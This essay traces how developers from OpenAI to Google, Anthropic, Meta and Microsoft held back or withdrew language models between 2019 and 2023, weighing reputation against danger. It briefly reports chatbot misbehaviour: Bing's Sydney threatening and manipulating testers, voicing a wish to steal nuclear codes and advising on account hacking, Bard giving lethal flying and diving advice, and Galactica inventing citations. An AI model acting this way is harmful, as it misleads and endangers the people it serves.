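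Withholding the model was also achieving less by then. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy had announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI's policy. He later changed his mind. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy within days of OpenAI's August release. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

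OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after looking for misuse, finding little, and concluding that waiting longer would prevent almost none. It had not fixed the problem that led it to withhold the model, but it was not simply responding to a loss of public interest either. Its reason for releasing the model was reasonable, but the evidence was thin because the largest version released before then had been public for only about three months.

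### How far GPT-2 counts against the claim

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model before any scandal and gave misuse as its reason, so GPT-2 is an early counterexample to the view that companies hold models back only for fear of embarrassment. OpenAI may also have feared embarrassment, since if a fake news campaign had used GPT-2, the press would have named the company, and the bad publicity would have hurt it in addition to the campaign's harm to the public. Misuse such as spam and propaganda can also affect millions of people without coming close to a catastrophe.

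OpenAI also gave up little revenue by withholding GPT-2, because in February 2019 it was a non-profit with no products to sell. The decision brought it attention as well. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, writes that the company gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration of the model it was keeping from researchers, and that some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Journalists would have needed some access to check OpenAI's claims, but a company that only wanted to prevent misuse could have given security researchers access first and sought less publicity.

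Other developers' behaviour fits concern about misuse somewhat better than concern for a famous brand. Hugging Face, then a small start-up, published a conversational program based on GPT-2 but withheld the large version. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, and initially kept its larger versions private. AI21 Labs, another start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model. If only reputation had mattered, these less famous groups should have been quicker to publish everything. However, they may have feared looking reckless beside OpenAI, a reputational risk that OpenAI's example would have created.

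### Mockery and OpenAI's later verdict

Many researchers thought it was silly to hold back GPT-2. A user of Reddit's machine-learning forum jokingly asked whether he should keep his own model, a beginner's exercise in recognising handwritten digits, secret for fear of misuse. One AI publication printed an open letter asking OpenAI to release GPT-2. John Thickstun, a computer scientist, recalled in The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026) that the announcement had annoyed him because the risks seemed overblown and researchers could learn little without the model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, had a narrower objection. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes her view that a staged release did little good for a model others could easily copy, but might set a useful precedent.

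The hold also had defenders. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release at OpenAI, says many security experts thanked the company for its caution. Some researchers still recommended staged release four years later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI later largely agreed with the critics. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a blunter version that calls the caution "disproportionate". OpenAI explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap. It had believed that it could prepare for that only by practising on weak models. It now expected gradual progress, and thought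 it could learn more about safety by releasing each model and watching how people used it.

Brundage rejected this history. He wrote on X that "none of it" depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps while sharing the lessons was an early example of the policy OpenAI now favoured. The original announcement mostly supports him, since the misuses it listed were ordinary and immediate. But OpenAI also presented withholding the model as an experiment in how to publish AI research, so practice for later models was part of the motive. This makes GPT-2 weaker evidence that OpenAI thought the model itself was dangerous.

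Brundage was defending his own work, and by 2025 OpenAI had a large business that depended on frequent releases. Brundage worried that the company was setting up a rule under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay anything. Zvi adds that the fears look foolish only in hindsight, because nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the full model. A staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, drew a more cautious lesson in a 2024 retrospective that Simon Willison discussed on his weblog. Clark wrote that even someone who correctly foresees a risk may not know when it will arrive or how severe it will be, which makes such a prediction a poor basis for policy in the present.

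### Whether the hold became an embarrassment

Holding GPT-2 back embarrassed OpenAI, but the damage was limited. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, while the full model was still private. The ridicule also didn't stop OpenAI from restricting its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 only through a service on its own computers. Among its reasons, OpenAI listed the need to earn money first and later the ability to respond to misuse. Dario Amodei, the research director who had argued in 2019 that the world needed time to prepare, left with Clark and others to found Anthropic, which later withheld one of its own models.

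The longer-lasting effect of the GPT-2 episode was to make later warnings less credible. In July 2026, Thickstun cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt OpenAI's account of its agents' hacking. A few months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* had used GPT-2 to argue against Anthropic's warnings, saying that OpenAI eventually released the model and "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about the company. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* also recalled the episode, but concluded that readers should not dismiss Amodei's warnings.

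A developer that fears this kind of mockery has a reason to hold a dangerous model back quietly, or to blame the delay on something else. The public record would then understate how often developers hold models back because they are dangerous.

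## 2020 to 2023: Google's decision to hold back LaMDA

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Managers refused to release it to the public, and refused again after its developers turned it into LaMDA, a far more capable model. Google did not give the public a general-purpose chatbot until March 2023, nearly four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Unlike Tay, LaMDA had not embarrassed its maker when Google held it back, but one of Google's most senior executives told staff that the company's reputation was a reason for caution.

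### What Meena and LaMDA could do

Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers chat with it and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second question because a program that answers only "I don't know" and "ok" makes sense 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best older chatbot.

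This score didn't cover safety. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in Google's announcement of the model, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, that the company was not offering an outside demonstration for now because of safety and bias challenges. They added that Google might release the model itself within months to help other researchers.

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, had up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it in May 2021 by playing two recorded conversations in which it spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google said it might use LaMDA in Assistant, Search and Workspace, according to 9to5Google (2023).

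### How Google measured safety and accuracy

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) sets out rules that the model's replies should never break. Crowd workers chatted with LaMDA, sometimes trying to provoke it, and three workers checked each reply against the rules. A reply counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two of the three found no violation.

The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict these verdicts, along with ratings of quality. For each message it receives, LaMDA generates several replies and discards those with a low predicted safety score. It then sends the remaining reply with the highest value of 3 × *P*(sensible) + *P*(specific) + *P*(interesting), where each *P* is the predicted chance that raters would give the reply that label.

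To measure accuracy, they took the replies that made a claim about the outside world and calculated the share that an authoritative source supported, which they called *groundedness*. To raise this share, they taught LaMDA to consult a search tool, a calculator and a translator before answering. In one conversation, LaMDA first drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a mention of her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

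LaMDA scored 73.2% for groundedness, so more than a quarter of its factual replies had no identifiable support, though some may have been true. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that the model still performed far below crowd workers on both safety and groundedness, and Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) called the safety measure "very early work".

The safety score can't show whether Google had more reason to fear embarrassment or harm, because it combined rules against both into a single number. The rules banned instructions for violent assault and encouragement of self-harm, but also shocking profanity and taking sides between political parties. The researchers described the single score as a key limitation because it left little room to separate one aim from another. They left LaMDA's malicious use and its potential to manipulate people for future research. They also noted that most of their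 testers found common problems but not the rare ones, some of which could be severe. Google was therefore much better equipped to notice a rude or false answer than an ability that could contribute to mass harm.

### Who asked for a launch

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of the argument inside Google. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the chatbot Meena as a side project. He was later joined by Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, then to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, and later to offer a public demonstration.

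Executives turned them down several times. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said Meena's team had wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had arranged for GPT-2. He said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, which had ruled out wider releases for various reasons. Microsoft's scandal over Tay had made some Google employees worry about such programs.

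The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives did not offer a public demonstration. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release anything. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates.

Most of this comes from unnamed current and former employees, and De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed. People who wanted a launch may remember the refusals as more timid than they were. But Google did not deny holding the chatbot back, and said there was a large gap between a research prototype and a product safe enough for daily use.

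Google eventually made a restricted release in August 2022. It began admitting small groups of people in the United States to AI Test Kitchen, an app in which they could try LaMDA on a few set exercises. In one exercise, LaMDA had to keep the conversation about dogs. The app let Google learn from users' complaints while giving them few chances to draw out anything shocking.

### The staff meeting of December 2022

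ChatGPT's sudden popularity led Google employees to ask whether the company had wasted the lead that LaMDA gave it, which was one of the most popular questions at a staff meeting in early December 2022. Newsio (2022), reprinting a CNBC report, describes the answers from Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division.

Dean said that Google had much more "reputational risk" than OpenAI and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Both men argued that a mistake would harm Google more because people need to trust its answers. Billions of people used its search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. According to Gizmodo, the worry was that if a chatbot made hateful or false statements, people might also stop trusting Google's other products.

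Dean said that factual accuracy was really important for products resembling search, and that bias, toxicity and safety were also paramount for other uses. He said language models "can make stuff up", and joked that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs. He thought the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout, although Google wanted to put it into real products and was already using it behind the scenes.

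These remarks are stronger evidence than a press release because Dean was speaking to colleagues. He had a reason to emphasise caution, since employees would rather hear that Google had chosen to wait than that it had fallen behind. But Google did have a chatbot, and the researchers who built it had asked to release it years earlier. Together with the earlier refusals, Dean's explanation establishes the weak version of the sceptics' claim, that reputation influences releases.

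It is less clear that reputation was decisive. A false answer about elephants harms only Google's image, but one about a drug could injure someone, and more people would see it if it came from Google. Dean mentioned reputation and safety together, and nothing he said shows which would have been enough by itself. The reports of the meeting don't mention any fear that LaMDA could contribute to mass harm, so we can't tell from Google's decision whether it would have held back a model for that reason.

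### Other reasons to wait

Google may have been protecting its search advertising. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links, where Google sells advertisements. Fox Business reports that executives feared for the company's reputation and its search business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* also mentions the risk to advertising. Google also had to consider the publishers of other websites, who could lose visitors if LaMDA condensed their pages into one paragraph.

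The risk to advertising revenue explains why Google might have kept LaMDA out of search, but not why it refused a limited release of Meena. Giving a few outside researchers access to the chatbot would have barely reduced that revenue, but they could have published its worst replies.

Computing costs are a weaker explanation for the same reason. Writing a reply with a 137-billion-parameter model takes far more computation than retrieving a list of links, and Google would have been paying for it for an enormous number of users. That could have delayed a full launch, but it doesn't explain the early refusals, and neither Nemade nor Dean gave it as a reason in these reports.

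Fairness has better support, since Nemade said Google's leaders gave it as a reason in 2020, long before they had to explain falling behind OpenAI. They applied principles dating from 2018, after employees had protested against a military contract. Employees also told Bloomberg that the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethics of building it into search, according to The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023). A dispute with Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, complicates this explanation. She said Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complained about the request. Google denied firing her and said the research lacked rigour. Her departure suggests that managers had other priorities when criticism of language models became public, though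 it doesn't prove that the company's concern for fairness was insincere.

Another explanation involves Blake Lemoine, an engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but dropped the plan when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. In June he published his conversations with the chatbot, and Google fired him the next month, saying his claims lacked merit and he had broken its confidentiality rules. His claim brought Google the kind of ridicule that sceptics have in mind. But it came at least a year after executives had refused earlier requests, so at most it prolonged the hold.

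### Google announces Bard

Google's leaders changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. According to Deccan Herald, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin returned in December 2022 for several meetings about what looked like the first notable threat in decades to the company's $149 billion search business. They approved plans to put more chatbot features into search. An internal presentation described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company accepted when releasing AI. Fortune (2023) reported that a memo told one AI team to prioritise a response to ChatGPT.

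Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bard's demonstration wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Alphabet's shares fell sharply (Mollman, 2023), and the company lost roughly $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting less to the error than to the prospect of Google losing searches to Microsoft, so the fall doesn't measure the cost of embarrassment alone.

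It was nevertheless the kind of public mistake that Dean had warned about two months earlier. Google still opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, which suggests that fear of embarrassment was no longer enough to stop a release.

Employees had objected too. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), another reprint of Bloomberg's report, drew on 18 current and former workers and on screenshots of internal discussions. One employee who tested Bard shortly before launch called it "a pathological liar", and another called it "cringe-worthy". An employee who asked how to land a plane said Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

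In February an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in a message to an internal group and added, "please do not launch". About 7,000 people saw the message. PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* reports Bloomberg's finding that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, overruled her own team's risk evaluation just before the launch. According to Digital Trends, managers had told the ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools.

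Some employees disagreed, saying in InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”* that the company's checks worked and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, two Google teams had also drawn up about 20 policy priorities for Bard, and some staff thought the company had set its standards thoughtfully.

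### Whether Google fixed the flaws first

Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and Bard may well have been a better product than the chatbot that executives rejected in 2020. As late as December 2022, though, Dean said the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout, and no published measurement shows that Google solved the problem of invented facts between then and March 2023. Its executives acknowledged that accuracy remained an issue, and people who had used tools based on LaMDA said it sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

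The employees' examples show that people inside Google knew about Bard's potentially lethal advice before the public did, and that the company launched Bard anyway. Testers remember and share the worst answers, so the examples don't show how often Bard went wrong.

When Google explained the change, it did not say that it had fixed anything. It said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Google also accepted lower scores on some tests for AI products that it called experimental. Calling a chatbot experimental may reduce the harm from false answers by warning people not to rely on it, but it also protects the company's reputation by lowering expectations.

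Google also changed its account of what Bard was for. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) reported that executives had introduced Bard largely as a service for search, then played down that purpose at a staff meeting on 2 March without giving specific alternatives. Dean had said in December that factual accuracy mattered especially in products resembling search. If Bard wasn't mainly a search product, its made-up claims were easier to excuse, even though the model was no more accurate.

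Waiting had clearly become riskier for Google. Before ChatGPT, it could leave LaMDA unreleased without losing many users to a competitor. By February 2023, it risked losing part of its main business to Microsoft. A scandal may also have become less damaging, because millions of people had by then kept using a chatbot that made things up. Google could have cared about its reputation throughout this period but given more weight to its commercial interests once they were under threat.

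The same change led Google to override concern for users' safety. Bad diving advice could injure someone, which is worse than an embarrassment but far short of a catastrophe. Google released Bard to the public in March 2023 despite the ridicule of its demonstration and the warnings about injury.

### The same researchers at a start-up

De Freitas and Shazeer allow an unusually close comparison between a famous company and a new one, because they tried to release similar technology at both. They spent more than a year asking Google for a public chatbot without success, then founded Character and released one within a year. Shazeer said in one interview that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In another he said large companies worry about launching something that can say anything, and compare how much they are risking with how much they have to gain.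 This is close to the incentive account, in which the start-up has less of a brand to lose.

OpenAI fits the same pattern. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would be a mistake to rely on it "for anything important right now". Google could hardly have said that about search, because it had built its business on people relying on its answers.

Character differed from Google in several ways that all favoured an earlier release. Its early audience was tiny compared with Google's, and people chatting with a simulated Socrates expect less accuracy than people using a search engine. Character also had no advertising business to protect and, as a new company, had nothing to sell until it launched. Its speed is therefore consistent with the reputational explanation but doesn't prove it.

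### Anthropic holds back its first Claude

Anthropic, a start-up of about 50 people, made the opposite choice from Character and OpenAI. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and decided not to release it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* that chief executive Dario Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune but worried about starting a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic kept testing Claude internally, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

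Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In AI, each developer gains by releasing first, but all may lose if the rush leaves too little time for safety work. One developer's restraint can't solve this if another has a similar product, as OpenAI soon showed. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

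Holding back Claude probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. Perrigo estimates that it lost the company billions of dollars, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very commercially expensive". But nobody in the summer of 2022 had seen how popular a chatbot could become, so Anthropic expected to lose less than it now appears to have lost. Many people who worked on AI safety also came to see the decision as proof that the company put safety before money, and that reputation helped distinguish it from larger rivals.

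Amodei has given his fullest explanations since then, when they also flattered his company. In a February 2026 interview quoted by NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would "not give us enough time to build these systems safely". *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* provides some earlier support, having reported in 2023 that employees' fears had kept the first Claude from the public.

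If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic gave up revenue because of a danger to other people, at a time when it had little brand to protect and no scandal to escape. That counts against the strong version of the sceptics' claim, that danger never decides whether a model is released. It isn't the clearest counterexample, though, because Anthropic mainly feared how rivals would respond to Claude, and a company could have that fear about a model harmless in itself.

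Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month as Bard, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT's launch led both companies to stop holding back their chatbots. Keeping Claude private could no longer prevent a race, which had been Anthropic's stated concern, because ChatGPT had already started one. Google's stated concern still applied, because Bard also made things up.

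## November 2022 to March 2023: Galactica withdrawn, ChatGPT and Bing kept online

On 15 November 2022 Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. It removed the demo two days later, after critics showed that the model invented facts. On 30 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also invented facts, and left it online. In February 2023 Microsoft faced worse publicity over the chatbot in its Bing search engine, and responded by limiting the length of conversations.

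Galactica, ChatGPT and Bing all tended to make things up, so that flaw can't by itself explain why only Galactica was withdrawn. The three launches are only a rough natural experiment, because the products, companies and audiences also differed.

### What Meta knew about Galactica

Scientists publish more than anyone can read. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report in *Galactica* that one preprint server received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022. They hoped that a language model could store and combine scientific knowledge, and trained one on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 48 million papers and from textbooks, encyclopedias and databases of proteins and chemicals. The largest version had 120 billion parameters, and the team used it to help write the paper that announced it.

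The researchers marked every citation in the training text, so Galactica learned to predict which paper an author would cite at a given point. A predicted citation can look normal even when the paper doesn't exist.

They also tested the model for bias and accuracy. One test measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, compared with 67.2% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law, Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time. That beat two other published models, but the researchers still called it low. They wrote that developers would need a way to verify a model's statements before using it in real products.

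Meta was less careful in promoting Galactica, which it advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

### The critics' examples

Scientists began posting Galactica's mistakes within hours. It wrote a history of bears in space as readily as an article about proteins. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, said 85% of an encyclopedia entry it wrote about him was wrong. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) also reported tests by Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in which Galactica cited papers that didn't exist. Black feared that such text would end up in real submissions, and that researchers would then be cited for papers they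 had never written.

People also got Galactica to produce offensive text, including on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass. Yet Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice, probably because of an automatic filter. If so, the filter was a crude form of brand safety, much like Zo's refusal to discuss religion. It blocked searches for research on a major disease but didn't stop Galactica from inventing references.

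Meta had launched Galactica knowing that it made things up. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, wrote a year later that his eight-person team was overstretched and had released "without checks" a *base model*, one without further training in how to answer people (quoted in Willison, 2023). The team had expected roughly the criticisms it received, and put four warnings about false statements on the demo. It also wanted to learn what scientists would ask so that it could train the model further.

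In August 2022 Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which made false and offensive remarks. That scandal did not make Meta much more cautious either, since it opened Galactica to everyone three months later.

### Who took the demonstration down

Meta removed the demonstration early on Thursday 17 November. In a statement, it thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". LeCun was angrier and tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

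In a blog post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, the statistician Andrew Gelman replied that Meta had made the decision to take Galactica down and shouldn't blame outsiders for it. LeCun answered in the comments that Galactica's developers had been so distraught at the reaction that they took the demo down themselves, and that neither the public relations staff nor the managers of Meta's AI laboratory had made the decision. In January 2023 he said the team had acted to protect its mental health, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*.

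Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, gave a different reason in an interview with VentureBeat (2023), saying Meta removed the demonstration so that people would not be "misled into using it". She described Galactica as a research project that the public had treated as a finished product for writing papers. She said Meta had "probably misjudged" the public's expectations and that she would now manage the release more closely.

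Both accounts may be true, since people can be upset by criticism and still accept some of it. LeCun had promoted Galactica, so he had a reason to deny that executives had given in to bad press. But if he was right, a team of eight took the demonstration down to stop the public insults, and no manager weighed the damage to Meta's brand against the demonstration's value. That would still be a withdrawal over embarrassment, but caused by the team's distress rather than the company's incentives. The team's distress also explains only the first few days. Managers could have restored the demonstration once the team had recovered, but a year later VentureBeat was still describing Galactica as a service that had lasted three days.

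### The weights stayed available

Meta removed only the website where people could type in questions and left up the *weights*, the file of trained parameters that lets anyone with suitable computers run the model. Meta's statement described the models as available to researchers, but The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that anyone could still use the code. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, still offered the largest version in 2026. Its description there, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, forbids commercial use and warns that the model often produces false statements.

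This choice fits concern about criticism better than concern about danger. Someone who wanted to flood journals with fake papers would prefer the weights to the website, because they could run the model without Meta's filter or any record of their requests, and Meta could never take their copy back. Removing the website did make it harder for people to take screenshots of the model's output. Gelman also found it odd to pause a demonstration while leaving the models available.

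Meta's defenders reasonably reply that the website and the downloadable model had very different users. A student who visits a website may believe what he reads, but someone who downloads a language model and gets it running almost certainly knows that it makes things up. At two bytes per parameter, the 120-billion-parameter version takes up about 240 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold. If the danger was that people would be misled, as Pineau said, removing the website dealt with most of it.

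The reply is weaker against deliberate fakery. Meta also released a version with 6.7 billion parameters, which needs only about 13 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer. It scored 19% on TruthfulQA, lower than the largest version, but that might not matter to a forger. Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch took the risk of fakery seriously. Its letter, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, supported the research but said Meta should have assessed the likely harm more thoroughly before opening the demo.

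### ChatGPT launches with the same flaw

On the day of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman showed it to MIT Technology Review (2022). He asked about DALL-E, OpenAI's own image generator, and ChatGPT described the wrong kind of system. "It's totally wrong," he said. ChatGPT corrected itself after he challenged it, which he could do only because he already knew the answer.

OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It said this was hard to fix, partly because training had no source of truth to check answers against, and because a more cautious model would refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

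OpenAI kept ChatGPT online throughout, though users soon found plenty of errors. An essay that Communications of the ACM reprinted from Marcus's newsletter said ChatGPT made the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors and couldn't reliably count to four. Eight weeks after the launch, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) explained that it still could not tell fact from fiction.

LeCun said Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT, and Pineau said it invented less than other models because it had learned from scientific literature. Both were defending their own company. Meta's published tests, run before ChatGPT existed, compared Galactica's truthfulness with that of two older public models. Still, nobody at OpenAI claimed to have solved the problem of false information.

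ChatGPT could also mislead far more people than Galactica, since it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. If the companies had decided mainly by how many people might believe a false answer, OpenAI would have had more reason than Meta to withdraw its product.

### Why ChatGPT survived its errors

OpenAI had promised less than Meta. It called ChatGPT a research preview and listed the model's faults in the announcement. Meta had also published warnings, but it had told scientists that Galactica could write their papers. A false reference is much more damaging in a tool for writing papers than in a chatbot that people use for poems and songwriting tips.

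Galactica also lacked RLHF. It continued whatever text it received, so a request for an article praising something vile produced one. OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT on human rankings of its answers, and ChatGPT turned down many such requests. A reporter who had been disappointed by Galactica's antisemitic output asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes, and wrote in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* that she was happy to find safeguards in place.

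RLHF reduced offensive answers much more reliably than false ones. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* found that people could still manipulate ChatGPT into giving dangerous answers, and that it still produced misinformation. OpenAI had made the most progress on the kind of output most likely to cause a scandal. That may have been because of the method's limits, since a rater recognises a slur immediately but may have to look up a date.

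Meta was also an easier target. LeCun blamed part of the reaction to Galactica on prejudice against the company, and in January 2023 he tweeted that established firms "have less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups" by releasing flawed public demonstrations (quoted in Fast Company's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*). Asked why Meta had released nothing like ChatGPT, he joked to reporters that Google and Meta had a lot to lose "by putting out systems that make stuff up", according to Futurism. Jeff Dean had told Google's staff something similar a month earlier.

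The two models also had different audiences. Galactica's most vocal users were scientists who cared about references and were checking whether it got their own fields right. ChatGPT's users were mostly delighted, and their enthusiasm drowned out the complaints. OpenAI hadn't planned on this, since the attention reportedly surprised its own team. At launch it could expect only a modest gain from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was already a hit by the time its errors were widely known.

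So comparing ChatGPT with Galactica doesn't show whether OpenAI kept ChatGPT online because it had become so valuable or because the embarrassment was mild. Bing is a more useful case because the embarrassment was severe.

### Bing's chatbot Sydney

Microsoft offered its new Bing to a limited group of testers in February 2023. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, threatened some of them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married. It also told him it wanted to steal nuclear codes, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply*. Roose wrote that the conversation had unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep.

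Other testers reported more ordinary failures. *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described Bing insisting that the year was 2022 and telling a person who disagreed that he had "not been a good user". Testers also said the chatbot had advised them on hacking a Facebook account and told a racist joke.

Microsoft blamed long conversations in *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week. After 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which one it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone, so hostile or intimate conversations became more intense. GeekWire reported that Microsoft published this explanation the night before Roose's column appeared, so the company had begun to acknowledge the problem before the most famous story about it.

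Within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In a later update, the company set the limit at six turns and said it intended to raise it. The update also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies.

A limit of six turns was a sensible response to a fault that appeared after 15 questions. It also meant giving up the long, exploratory chats that Microsoft had praised in the same first-week post as an unexpected success with users. Bad press therefore changed the product but didn't end it. The limit could do little, though, about a bad answer at the start of a chat, such as advice on breaking into someone's account. Fortune (2023) quoted Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, acknowledging that his team still had to reduce inaccurate and harmful answers.

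By May, Microsoft was opening the chatbot to more people. Microsoft (2023) described the public preview as "critical to our success".

### The earlier tests in India

Microsoft had received at least one complaint about the same behaviour before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) linked to the thread, which Microsoft has since taken down.

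Gupta had said that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI. The chatbot turned abusive, and when he threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would believe him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* argued from this exchange that Microsoft knew about the problem and launched the chatbot anyway.

One complaint on a support forum doesn't prove that the people who approved the launch knew of the problem. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) provides better evidence. It reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to remove aggressive replies dating back to November. Microsoft also told Futurism that Sydney was an old name for a feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing more than a year before. Microsoft could reasonably have believed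 that newer models and months of tuning had solved the problem.

Even on that generous reading, Microsoft knew from Tay what kind of scandal to expect and how quickly one could spread. It still released the Bing chatbot to testers in 169 countries, and limited conversations only after the press had reported the strange replies.

### Llama's access form and the leak

The reaction to Galactica affected how Meta released its next language model, Llama, on 24 February 2023. Anyone could use Galactica, but researchers had to apply for access to Llama, and Meta approved them case by case. When someone asked LeCun why they had to fill in a form, he answered that the last time Meta made such a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy society.

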